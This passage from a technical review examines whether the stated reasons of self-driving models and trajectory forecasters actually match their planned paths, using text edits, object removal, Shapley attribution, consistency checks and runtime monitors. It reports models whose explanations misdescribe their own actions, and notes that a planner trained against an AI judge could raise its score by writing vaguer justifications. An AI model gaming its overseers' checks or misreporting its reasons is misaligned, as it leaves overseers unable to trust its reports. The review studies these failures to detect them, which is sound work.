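to one side of where it would be on a straight road. Over 60 metres on a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, that is 1.8 metres. A car that nudges half a metre to the left on a right-hand bend therefore finishes about 1.3 metres to the right, and counts as contradicting a statement that was true.

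Curvature probably can't explain the whole result. If left and right nudges were equally common on both kinds of bend, curvature would move the agreement rate towards 50 per cent, but the medians for left and right nudges of half a metre should still be about a metre apart. For Alpamayo-1.5 they are 0.01 metres apart. However, a car that nudges around a parked truck often returns to the middle of the lane, so the nudge would not show at the endpoint, and medians from 155 scenes are imprecise.

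AutoVLA's gap of 7 metres suggests that many of its statements concern real turns, where a gentle bend in the road makes little difference. The gap between 93 and 46 per cent may therefore partly reflect the difference between turns and nudges. A fairer test would change "left" to "right" in the same scene and measure how far and in which direction the path moves sideways. Both paths follow the same road, so its curvature would largely cancel out.

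### Removing the object that the text names

Manalu and colleagues also tested AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models by erasing the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera frames. The model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path. They did this for 157 objects with Alpamayo-1.5, 164 with Alpamayo-R1 and 104 with AutoVLA.

A poor edit could itself change the path, so five people rated three editing programs from 1 to 5. ObjectClear averaged 4.61, and the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear can also remove an object's shadow and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow of an erased vehicle's tail lights.

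The new explanations consistently left out the erased object. This is encouraging, but the test is fairly easy, because a model that merely describes its images would pass. The paths didn't always follow the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first nudged right "due to the stopped truck" on the left. Without the truck, its explanation described a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed almost the same. The truck therefore probably didn't determine the original path, unless something else in the scene was enough to produce the same path without it.

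Manalu and colleagues found these mismatches by inspecting the outputs. Their experiment shows that the text can fail to match the path after an object disappears, but they don't report how often this happens.

### When an edit changes nothing

A model's trajectory can stay the same after an edit to its text even if the model normally uses that text. The images may contain the same information, or the edited text may be so unlike the text the model usually generates that the model fails to use it.

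Editing a reason is informative only if the text can affect the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive because its planning component doesn't receive the reasoning. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, argue that in such a case the text's contribution is "not applicable" rather than zero, although their tables print some of these values as 0.00. The distinction is useful because a missing connection already explains why the text has no effect, while a measured zero still needs an explanation.

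Overlapping information can hide a text's influence on the trajectory. If the images show a red light and the text mentions it, removing the mention may change nothing because the images still show the light. A researcher can test for this by hiding the images as well. Shapley attribution handles such overlaps by averaging a factor's effect over many combinations of the other factors.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gave two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5, five false explanations for a scene where the car accelerates through a green light. These included an approaching pedestrian, a red light that required immediate braking, and turns to the left and right. While the models could use the cameras, none of the explanations visibly changed either model's path. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart, and hiding the car's recent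 motion as well spread them further. OpenREAD can evidently use its text, but the images normally outweigh it.

The text had no effect on Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory even when the images and recent motion were hidden, so overlap between the text and those inputs can't explain the result. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the model's trajectory component never uses the explanation. That conclusion conflicts with the average effects of 0.48 to 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured for the same model.

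A single scene is weak evidence for "never". An average change of 0.64 metres could come from a 6.4-metre change in a tenth of the scenes and no change in the rest, so most scenes might show nothing. The two studies may also insert the text differently. But both find that Alpamayo-1.5 plans almost the same path without its explanation, as long as it has the images and recent motion.

Hiding the images can also break a model. Chembu and colleagues ran the same test on two general-purpose vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Cosmos-Reason2. With the images hidden, the models' paths shrank to almost nothing or lost any sensible shape. A researcher who measured only distance might mistake this failure for a strong response to the text.

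Editing a model's reasoning also calls for caution because it can produce text that the model would not naturally write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that artificial edits to language models' reasoning had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling. Resampling avoids unnatural text because the model itself generates many versions of its reasoning, and the researcher selects those with the property of interest.

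The same method should work for a VLA that samples its text. If the model writes "yield" in 20 of 100 attempts at the same scene and "proceed" in the other 80, the researcher can compare the paths that follow each decision. Since the scene is identical, a systematic difference between the two groups has to come from the text, although not necessarily from that one word. The drawback is that some decisions almost never occur naturally. A model with a clear view of a red light may not write "accelerate" once in a thousand attempts.

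Resampling by Macar and colleagues also showed that important planning statements are hard to remove, because the model may write them again after the edit. If a researcher deletes "stop for the pedestrian" from the middle of a VLA's reasoning and lets the model finish writing, the model may reach the same decision two sentences later. The path would then stay the same even though it depends on that decision.

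### A command can follow the text when the path does not

Lin and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto found that false text had a much stronger effect. Their model writes its reasoning and then produces either a navigation command, such as a direction, or a path to a target. When they replaced the reasoning with unrelated text, the F1 score for commands fell from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent.

To address the problem of unfamiliar text, they also tried an edit that still resembled the model's usual writing. They kept the model's own description of the scene and randomly inverted only the direction words. The score fell to 16.80 per cent, so the commands evidently depend on the conclusion of the reasoning.

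The same edits had little effect on the accuracy of paths. The average error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the unrelated text and to 1.88 with the inverted directions. The difference between commands and paths makes sense, because a command nearly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, while a path requires distances and road shapes that the text may not contain.

Lin and colleagues also measured how far the reasoning raised the probability of the correct output. With $d$ as that output, $v$ as the images, $p$ as the prompt, $r$ as the reasoning and $\tilde r$ as meaningless padding of the same length, the contribution is

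$$c_r=\log P(d\mid v,p,r)-\log P(d\mid v,p,\tilde r).$$

The average was 1.81 for commands, so the reasoning typically made the correct command about six times as probable. For paths, the average was only 0.09, a factor of about 1.1. An engineer who tested only the commands would greatly overestimate how much the text controls the car's path.

However, the path errors don't show how far the paths moved, because they measure the distance to a recorded path. A path 1.8 metres to the left of the recorded one has the same error as a path 1.8 metres to the right, although the two are 3.6 metres apart. The false text may therefore have moved the paths further than the small increase in error suggests. Manalu and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the distance between the paths before and after the edit.

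### Text that reports without steering

A well-established null result shows that the explanation's text didn't steer the trajectory, but the text may still accurately describe what did.

Research on models that answer questions about pictures supports this distinction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on about 5,300 pairs of pictures, each made up of an original and a copy with one object erased. The study used total variation distance to measure how far the answer probabilities shifted, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the erased object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when erasing it causes a large shift.

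Explanations written before the answer did not reliably identify the objects that influenced it. They sometimes omitted an object whose removal substantially changed the answer probabilities and mentioned one whose removal hardly changed them. Explanations written after the answer identified the influential objects better, even though an editing test would have shown that they had no influence on the answer, which had already been given.

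The study also included a control for the images, comparable to paraphrasing a text. The editing program processed pictures with instructions to preserve their content, and this shifted the answers less than removing an object did. The main effect therefore didn't come from the editing process alone.

A simpler score in the same study was much less informative because it counts a failure only when the model's top answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object. If the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 pairs and the explanation omits the object every time, the score is still 95 per cent. A driving test that recorded only whether "yield" became "proceed" would have a similar weakness, since most of the path changes in these experiments are too small to change the manoeuvre.

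Developers may have good reason to choose models whose text can't affect their driving. Lin and colleagues trained a version that decides first and explains afterwards. Compared with the version that reasons first, it had a higher command score (74.50 per cent against 72.14) and a slightly lower path error (1.80 metres against 1.83). If such a model brakes and then writes "yielding to the pedestrian", editing the sentence can't show whether the pedestrian made it brake.

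The opposite error can also occur, where a misleading explanation passes an editing test. A VLA might infer "pedestrian ahead" from the car's falling speed, without using any evidence of a pedestrian, and then brake because of its own sentence. The explanation would pass because changing the sentence would change the path.

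## Testing a reason by changing the scene

If a model infers "pedestrian ahead" from the car's falling speed, removing the pedestrian while leaving the speed unchanged will reveal the problem, because the model's output will stay the same. A test that edits the model's text can miss this. Removing objects also suits forecasters, which usually write no text and take as input a set of tracks that a researcher can edit directly. Manalu and colleagues had to erase objects from camera images, but a researcher can remove a track by marking all its measurements as invalid.

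The rule determines how the forecast should change. If cars yield to pedestrians waiting at crosswalks, then deleting the pedestrian, or moving them 20 metres along the pavement, should lower the probability of "yield", and adding a pedestrian at an empty kerb should raise it. A change in the wrong direction, even a large one, counts against the rule. The researcher can also create scenes where the pedestrian and the braking lead car don't appear together, so she no longer depends on the few such recordings, five in a hundred in the earlier example.

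### Dividing a forecast between two road users

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crosswalk and the lead car is braking. The researcher runs the forecaster on four versions of the scene.

| Road users in the scene | Probability of "yield" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.2 |
| Lead car only | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Together, the two road users raise the probability by 0.7. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides this increase between them. To calculate it, the researcher adds the road users to the scene one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. With $N$ as the set of $n$ road users and $v(S)$ as the output when only the road users in $S$ are present, the share of road user $i$ is

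$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Two road users have only two orders, so each difference counts for half:

$$\phi_{\text{pedestrian}}=\tfrac12(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.7)=0.1,$$

$$\phi_{\text{lead car}}=\tfrac12(0.7-0.1)+\tfrac12(0.8-0.2)=0.6.$$

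The shares add up to the total effect of 0.7, a property that *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining the behaviour of groups, calls efficiency. The waiting pedestrian contributed only a seventh of the increase, so the explanation "because a pedestrian is waiting" leaves out the main cause.

### When either road user is enough

Now suppose the probability of "yield" is 0.1 with neither road user and 0.8 in the other three versions. Removing only the pedestrian or only the lead car leaves the probability at 0.8. A researcher who removed one road user at a time would therefore reject the pedestrian rule, even though the pedestrian alone is enough to produce the forecast. The Shapley value of each road user is $\tfrac12(0.7)+\tfrac12(0)=0.35$, half of the total increase of 0.7.

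Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, describe the same problem with two pedestrians who both block a car's path. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, discuss it using an election won 11 to 0. No single vote decided the result, but any of them would have if five others had gone the other way. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is here the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6. At the crosswalk, removing the lead car is enough to make the forecast depend on the pedestrian, so the pedestrian's responsibility is 1/2.

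An even split can also give a rule too much credit. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it otherwise, but it wasn't the cause. Suppose a forecaster first checks for a braking lead car, and checks for a pedestrian only if there is no such car. Its four outputs could be the same as those above, so the pedestrian would still get a Shapley value of 0.35, even though the forecaster doesn't check for the pedestrian when both road users are present. Adding and removing road users can't distinguish this forecaster from one that uses both, so the researcher would have to examine the computation itself.

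### What moves a forecast and what improves it

In these examples, $v$ is the forecast. Most Shapley studies of forecasters instead set $v$ to the forecast's accuracy, often measured by negative log-likelihood, which is high when the forecaster gave a low probability to the path actually taken. Their attributions therefore show what helped the forecast match the recorded path, rather than what moved the forecast.

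Attribution to the forecast and attribution to accuracy can disagree. In the first example, suppose "yield" and "proceed" are the only possible outcomes. If the driver yields, the pedestrian lowers the negative log-likelihood by 0.41 and the lead car lowers it by 1.67, so both improve accuracy. If the driver proceeds, the pedestrian raises it by 0.26 and the lead car by 1.24, so both reduce accuracy. The forecast and its causes are the same in both cases, because the forecast was complete before the driver acted. A rule offered as the reason for a forecast therefore needs a test based on the forecast rather than its accuracy. Attribution to accuracy is still useful to developers who want to know which information a model uses well.

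In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model that plans the car's own path, by removing objects one at a time from images of 210 scenes. In 49.3 per cent of cases, the removal reduced the error of the model's best path. Among the objects whose removal moved the planned path most, the size of the movement had almost no correlation with the change in error (0.03).

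Random variation could also produce a figure close to half. Only about 40 per cent of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three across three runs with different random seeds. Panda and colleagues think this is partly because cues overlap, as when a person on the crosswalk and two red lights all require a stop. A researcher can estimate how much results vary by chance by running the unedited scene several times.

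### Two early studies of forecasters

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, brought Shapley attribution to trajectory forecasting to measure how much the target's own past and its neighbours contributed to accuracy. On nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings, and on two collections that mostly show pedestrians and cyclists, even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing on average. When they inserted a random road user from another moment or scene, it contributed about as much as the real neighbours.

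One of the forecasters tested was Trajectron++, the learned half of Veer and colleagues' system, which combines rules with a neural network. On nuScenes, its average error was 0.49 metres with or without neighbours. On recordings of basketball games, removing the other players and the ball raised its error by 36 per cent. The same design could therefore learn to use neighbours when they mattered enough.

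If a forecasting model doesn't use information about nearby road users, a rule that includes a pedestrian can't faithfully explain its forecasts. Makansi and colleagues warn that a low Shapley value doesn't rule out a real influence on the driver, because the model may not have learned that influence. Their averages are also weak evidence about rare situations, which may include a car approaching a waiting pedestrian.

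Roelofs and colleagues, from Google and Waymo, found that forecasters did respond to other road users, but often to the wrong ones. Five people watched each recording and marked every road user who might have influenced a human driver. The researchers counted a road user as causal if any of the five marked it, and on average 13 per cent were causal. They then deleted all the others and reran several forecasters, which predicted the path of the recording car. The driver would presumably have done the same without the deleted road users, so the forecasts should have barely changed. Instead, the error of the best candidate path rose or fell by an average of 25 to 38 per cent of its original value.

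The number of deletions explains much of this result. Averaged over the forecasters, deleting all the causal road users changed the error by 0.145 metres. Deleting all the non-causal ones, which were more numerous, changed it by almost as much (0.131 metres), but the change fell to 0.051 metres when the researchers deleted only as many non-causal road users as there were causal ones. The forecasters were therefore more sensitive to the road users that people considered relevant.

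For MultiPath++, one of the forecasters, deleting the causal road users reduced the error in 43 per cent of scenes. Roelofs and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with each other, without using the recorded path. They drew the six candidate paths from before and after the deletion on a grid of half-metre squares, and divided the number of squares that both sets crossed by the number that at least one set crossed. But this measure ignores probabilities. If a forecaster kept the same six paths and shifted all its probability from "proceed" to "yield", it would still score 1, meaning no change. Total variation distance is a better choice for a yield rule because it measures changes in probability.

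If the car was in a queue, labellers had to mark only the vehicle directly ahead, even if one further forward had caused the braking. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that this leaves out indirect influences. They add that removing several road users together may have an effect even if removing each one alone has none, so some of the changes that Roelofs and colleagues measured may have been correct.

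Rahimi and colleagues simulated groups of pedestrians, then removed one pedestrian at a time and reran the simulation to measure the true change in the target's path. They then checked whether six forecasters predicted that change. The errors were about ten times as large for neighbours who had influenced the target as for those who hadn't, and the forecaster they examined in detail usually underestimated the influence. They conclude that recent forecasters already handle irrelevant neighbours fairly well. This is weak evidence that the forecasters can tell which neighbours matter, because a forecaster that ignored everyone would also do well on irrelevant ones.

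### Super Agents and the insertion test

In *Super Agents and Confounders*, Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to separate the road users that improve a forecaster's accuracy (Super Agents) from those that reduce it (Confounding Agents). They studied five recent forecasters and trained each one several times with different random seeds.

The analysis includes an insertion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues originally devised for images. The researcher starts with an empty scene and adds road users in order of attributed importance, highest first. If the ranking is right, the output should change sharply at the start. In the first crosswalk example, adding the lead car and then the pedestrian raises the probability of "yield" from 0.1 to 0.7 and then to 0.8, while the opposite order raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.8. The larger initial increase supports ranking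 the lead car first. A deletion test starts with the full scene and removes road users instead. Removing the lead car first lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, while removing the pedestrian first lowers it only to 0.7.

Jost and colleagues added the most helpful road users first. The forecaster's error fell, then rose again as they added the harmful ones. The table compares the average error of the best candidate, in metres, for the starting point, the set of Super Agents and the full scene.

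| Forecaster and data | No other road users | Super Agents only | All road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR, Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA, Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop, Waymo | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

For QEANet, the Super Agents alone reduced the error by 0.155 metres, and the Confounding Agents cancelled about 60 per cent of that gain. For MTR and EDA, the Confounding Agents cancelled only about 3 per cent of the gain from the Super Agents. The paper's general claim that harmful road users often nearly cancel out the helpful ones therefore fits QEANet much better than MTR or EDA.

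Even the larger gaps are hard to interpret, because Jost and colleagues used the recorded path to select the Super Agents. If each neighbour nudged the forecast in a random direction, some nudges would bring it closer to the recorded path by luck, and keeping only those would reduce the error. A developer couldn't make this selection on the road, where the path isn't yet known. But the harmful effects were much stronger on new scenes than on the training scenes, which suggests that QEANet had learned some patterns that don't generalise.

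One trained copy of QEANet, run with five random seeds, was mostly consistent about which road users helped, but five copies trained separately on the same data agreed little more than chance would predict. The comparison was based only on whether each road user helped or harmed, so much of the disagreement may concern road users with very small effects. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that an explanation tested on one copy remains faithful after retraining.

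Jost and colleagues also compared MTR's attributions with the labels from Roelofs and colleagues. Road users that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely to improve accuracy, and the others helped about as often as chance would predict. They conclude that the model doesn't prioritise causally relevant road users, but their own deletion test suggests otherwise. Deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 62 per cent, while deleting the non-causal ones changed it by 13 per cent. For EDA, the figures were 73 and 17 per cent. The causal road users clearly had more influence on both models' forecasts, although they didn't reliably improve them.

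As a possible remedy, they added a component that compresses information about other road users before the forecaster uses it. This made MTR less sensitive to deletions and lowered its error slightly, from 0.673 to 0.664 metres on Waymo's validation data. These figures include crowded scenes left out of MTR's figures above. Separately trained copies still disagreed about which road users helped.

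### Edited scenes that could not occur

Deleting a pedestrian from a recording leaves other drivers' reactions in place. If the target car and the lead car were already slowing down for the pedestrian, the edited recording shows both cars braking for no visible reason. The forecaster may never have seen such a scene in training, so its output could change because the scene is unusual.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the changes they measured, since deleting every non-causal road user removes most of the traffic. They also suspect that forecasters use other vehicles to infer where the road is. In one edited scene, some predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. A researcher can control for such effects by also deleting an irrelevant pedestrian at about the same distance, such as one walking away from the road. Deleting the pedestrian in the rule should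 have a clearly larger effect, and in the right direction.

Another method, described in *CounterScene* (2026), changes one road user's behaviour and uses a learned traffic model to generate the others' responses. This makes the scene more realistic, but it can mix the pedestrian's direct effect on the forecast with effects that come through other road users. If the lead car no longer brakes once the pedestrian is removed, a lower probability of "yield" may come entirely from the lead car. Keeping the recorded braking isolates the forecaster's direct use of the pedestrian, which is what the rule is meant to describe.

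The researcher also has to choose a baseline to replace whatever is removed. Makansi and colleagues deleted neighbours but replaced the target's own past with a stationary track. A stationary track would be a poor baseline at a crosswalk, because a stationary car looks as if it is already yielding. A car approaching at constant speed would be a better baseline for testing the effect of braking. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses constant velocity as one of several ways to generate alternative scenes, though for a road user's future rather than its past.

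The choice of baseline may matter less for neighbours. When Makansi and colleagues replaced basketball players with random ones from other games instead of deleting them, the results barely changed. Still, the wording of a rule often suggests a suitable baseline. For "yield when a pedestrian is waiting", the baseline could be the same pedestrian walking away from the crosswalk. This keeps the number of tracked objects constant, so the result won't be distorted if the forecaster predicts lower speeds in crowded scenes.

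### Keeping the number of forecasts manageable

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of road users, or $2^n$ forecasts for $n$ road users. Jost and colleagues limited much of their Waymo analysis to scenes with at most 24 road users, which have almost 17 million combinations when all 24 are present. An average Argoverse 2 scenario has 73 tracks, and the 72 other than the target have about $5\times10^{21}$ combinations.

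Researchers therefore usually sample the possible orders at random. With 72 road users, 100 orders require roughly 7,200 forecasts, which is practical for an investigation after a collision but probably not for a display in a moving car.

Judging a single rule can take much less computation. The researcher could leave everything else in place and vary only the pedestrian, the lead car and the target's own braking, which gives eight combinations. The shares then measure what these factors add to that particular background, and they could be different on an empty street.

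### From an attribution to a verdict on a rule

Neither a single removal nor a Shapley value is enough to judge a reason, because different behaviour can give the same result. The table shows four forecasters in the scene with a waiting pedestrian and a braking lead car. The second column gives the probability each forecaster assigns to "yield" when the scene contains neither road user, only the pedestrian, only the lead car, and both.

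| What the forecaster responds to | Probabilities of "yield" | Drop when the pedestrian is removed | Pedestrian's Shapley value | Verdict on "because a pedestrian is waiting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the lead car | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Names a minor factor |
| Either road user | 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0.35 | Sufficient, but so is the lead car |
| Only the combination | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Incomplete |
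| Only the lead car | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 | 0 | 0 | False |

Removing the pedestrian doesn't distinguish the forecaster that responds to either road user from the one that ignores pedestrians. The Shapley value does, but it doesn't distinguish the forecaster that responds to either road user from the one that responds only when both are present. The four probabilities tell all the forecasters apart, so researchers should report them alongside the Shapley values.

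A forecast can depend strongly on the pedestrian even if the rule has no effect, because a network can learn from recordings that cars slow down near pedestrians. If the rule is a separate part of the system, the researcher can measure its role by switching it on and off, both with and without the pedestrian. In the earlier crosswalk scene, the yield rule raised the probability of "yield" from 0.30 to 0.64. Suppose that without the pedestrian, the probability is 0.25 whether the rule is on or off. Removing the pedestrian then lowers the probability by 0.39 with the rule on, but by only 0.05 with the rule off. The difference of 0.34 is the part of the pedestrian's effect that depends on the rule. If the system has a gate, the researcher should also check whether it closed when the pedestrian was removed.

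Researchers should set the standard before running the test. A reasonable standard would count the pedestrian as "a reason" if removing or adding them changes the forecast in the right direction, and by clearly more than the control edit does. To count as "the main reason", the pedestrian should also have the largest effect of the factors tested. None of these studies applied such a standard to a forecaster whose explanations are traffic rules, so it isn't known how many of those rules would pass.

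## Checking whether the stated reason matches the trajectory

Comparing a model's statement with the trajectory it planned requires only one output, so it takes much less compute than editing the planner's text or scene and rerunning the model for every edit. This check differs from the compliance checks described earlier, which compare a trajectory with a traffic rule. The results below all come from VLAs that plan the car's own path, since forecasting models rarely output reasons.

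### Turning a sentence into a measurement

Suppose a planner writes "slow down for the pedestrian". In its simplest measurable form, this means that the speed $v$ falls by more than some threshold $\epsilon$ between the start of the planned path and its end at time $T$:

$$v(T)-v(0)<-\epsilon .$$

The table applies this test to four invented paths, each six seconds long.

| Speed at 0, 3 and 6 seconds (m/s) | Change | Threshold of 0.5 m/s | Threshold of 1.0 m/s |
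|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0, 7.4, 7.2 | −0.8 | Match | Mismatch |
| 8.0, 6.0, 4.0 | −4.0 | Match | Match |
| 8.0, 5.0, 7.8 | −0.2 | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| 20.0, 19.4, 18.8 | −1.2 | Match | Match |

The car that ends at 7.2 metres per second passes or fails depending on the threshold, and neither threshold is obviously right. The car that drops to 5.0 and recovers fails under both, although it may have slowed to let the pedestrian cross. A test based on the lowest speed would pass it. The fast car passes under both thresholds, although it loses only 6 per cent of its speed and could just be coasting.

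Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, applied tests like this to Alpamayo-R1, running it three times on each of 100 recorded scenes. A stop required a final speed below 0.5 metres per second. The threshold for slowing was 1.0, but the formula compares it with a change in speed, while the paper gives its unit as metres per second squared. A car that goes from 8 to 4 metres per second over six seconds passes if the threshold is a change in speed, but fails if it is a deceleration, because the car's average deceleration is only 0.67 metres per second squared.

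The path matched 62.1 per cent of the statements about stopping and 69.0 per cent of those about slowing. Some of the failures may be cars that were still braking when the path ended. A car that brakes from 12 metres per second at 1.5 metres per second squared is still moving at 3 after six seconds, so it fails the test for stopping even though it would stop 3 metres further on. (The paper also reports a mean consistency of 48.3 per cent. That is lower than the rate for any action it lists, so it's unclear what else went into the average.)

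Every statement about nudging to one side matched the path. This is surprising because Manalu and colleagues found that a driving VLA's path doesn't always match the manoeuvre its text describes. Mayumu and colleagues give no formula for nudges, so it's unclear how strict their test was.

### Five checks on one output

Many statements are too complicated to check with a speed threshold, so Foutter and colleagues used a language model to judge them. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, such as "yield, lane keeping", before it produces a path. Gemini 3.1 Pro receives this output with the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a chart of the speed along it. It makes five yes-or-no judgements, listed in the table below, and an output counts as consistent only if it passes all five.

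Four people labelled 100 outputs to validate Gemini as a judge. Gemini agreed with their majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the check. The labellers often disagreed with each other on the checks that involve the image, so those results are less certain.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce Gemini's judgements. Its 40,000 training examples include outputs with deliberately swapped or falsified parts. They used Pinocchio's probability $P_e$ that an output passes check $e$ as a reward for the planner, alongside accuracy:

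$$r=-\text{ADE}+\sum_{e=1}^{5}\log P_e+r_{\text{format}} .$$

The last term rewards correctly formatted output. Because of the logarithm, one clear failure lowers the reward sharply. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms sum to −0.53, but if one of them falls to 0.01, the sum is −5.03. That drop lowers the reward as much as another 4.5 metres of average error would.

The table shows the share of outputs that passed each check on about 20,000 German scenes. All the planners started from the same model, trained by ordinary fine-tuning to imitate reasons and paths. One was then rewarded for accuracy alone, and another for output that a language model rated as similar to the reference reasoning and path.

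| Check | Fine-tuning only | Accuracy reward | Similarity reward | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scene description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| The scene supports the justification | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| The manoeuvre fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| The path carries out the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| The path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
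| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| ADE (metres) | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |

After fine-tuning alone, the manoeuvre nearly always fitted the justification, but the path fitted the justification less than half the time. The model had learned to write coherent text much better than to drive in line with it. Rewarding accuracy improved the match between path and justification as a side effect, presumably because the text imitates descriptions of human driving, so a path closer to the human driver's fits it more often.

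Compared with the accuracy reward, Pinocchio raised the share of fully consistent outputs by 18 points, but it also raised the trajectory error by 0.155 metres. That is an increase of 3.7 per cent, although the paper gives it as about 5. Pinocchio beat the similarity reward by only 4 points and did worse on the two checks that depend most on the scene.

The improvement is harder to interpret because Gemini wrote the reasons that the planner first imitated, labelled the examples that trained Pinocchio, and scored the finished planners. Since Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels, training a planner against it should raise Gemini's scores even where Gemini is wrong. Gemini was also told to count a justification as fitting the path if it makes no specific claim about speed or movement, so a planner could improve its score by writing "proceed with care" instead of "slow down". Foutter and colleagues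 don't report whether the justifications became vaguer.

They also added a hazard, such as a fallen cyclist, to 66 scenes and tested the planners on them. The strictest score counted a scene only if the reason and the path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other. The Pinocchio planner achieved this in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, from about three scenes to about five.

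### Checking each plan as the car drives

A consistency check could also run during driving and give a warning when the car's plan doesn't match its stated intention. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) developed monitors for this purpose and tested them on 150 outputs they recorded from Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation.

The researchers first judged whether each reason was worth comparing with a path. They rejected 50 of the 150, mostly because the reason relied on something the images didn't support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. They found that the path didn't match the stated manoeuvre in 26 of the remaining 100 cases.

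The simplest monitor translates the text and the path into labels, such as "decelerate", and compares them. The other monitors give the text and measurements of the path to a language model or similar judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. One version receives only the car's positions and motion. A lane-aware version also receives the car's distance from the centre of the lane, calculated from a detailed map.

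Measuring the car's position relative to the lane helps because roads bend. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 generated "nudge left" to avoid a rubbish bin, and its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. But the lane also curved right, and the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. The statement was true, although a check on raw positions would probably reject it.

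| Monitor and judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Positions only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | – |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | – |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities instead of writing text, is the only judge fast enough to check nearly every plan, but almost half its alarms are false. Yu and colleagues did not measure the speed of Opus, the most accurate judge. They suggest that checking every plan may be unnecessary because successive plans overlap.

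The results here also depend on the threshold. If Opus with lane information raises an alarm only at a score of 1, it finds 27 per cent of the mismatches, and 88 per cent of its alarms are correct. If it also raises one at 3, it finds 96 per cent, but only 60 per cent of its alarms are correct. A car that brakes hard at every alarm would need the strict setting, while a developer collecting cases to review could use the loose one.

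Of the 26 paths that did not match the stated reason, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The lane-aware monitor caught all 7 with every judge, but no consistency check can be expected to catch an unsafe path that matches a misleadingly sensible reason.

These error rates apply only to the examples left after people removed the unreliable reasons. In traffic, the monitor would receive those reasons too. If the model wrote "nudge left to overtake" with a car coming the other way, the monitor would accept a path that moved left and flag one that stayed safely in its lane. The tests used recorded plans, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer. One person labelled most of the examples. The thresholds and prompts might also work less well with a different planner.

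### What a match leaves open

A mismatch shows that the statement misdescribes the planned action, provided that the threshold and the measurement are reasonable. For example, if a planner outputs "stop" but its path continues at a steady 8 metres per second, we can tell that the statement is wrong without examining the network.

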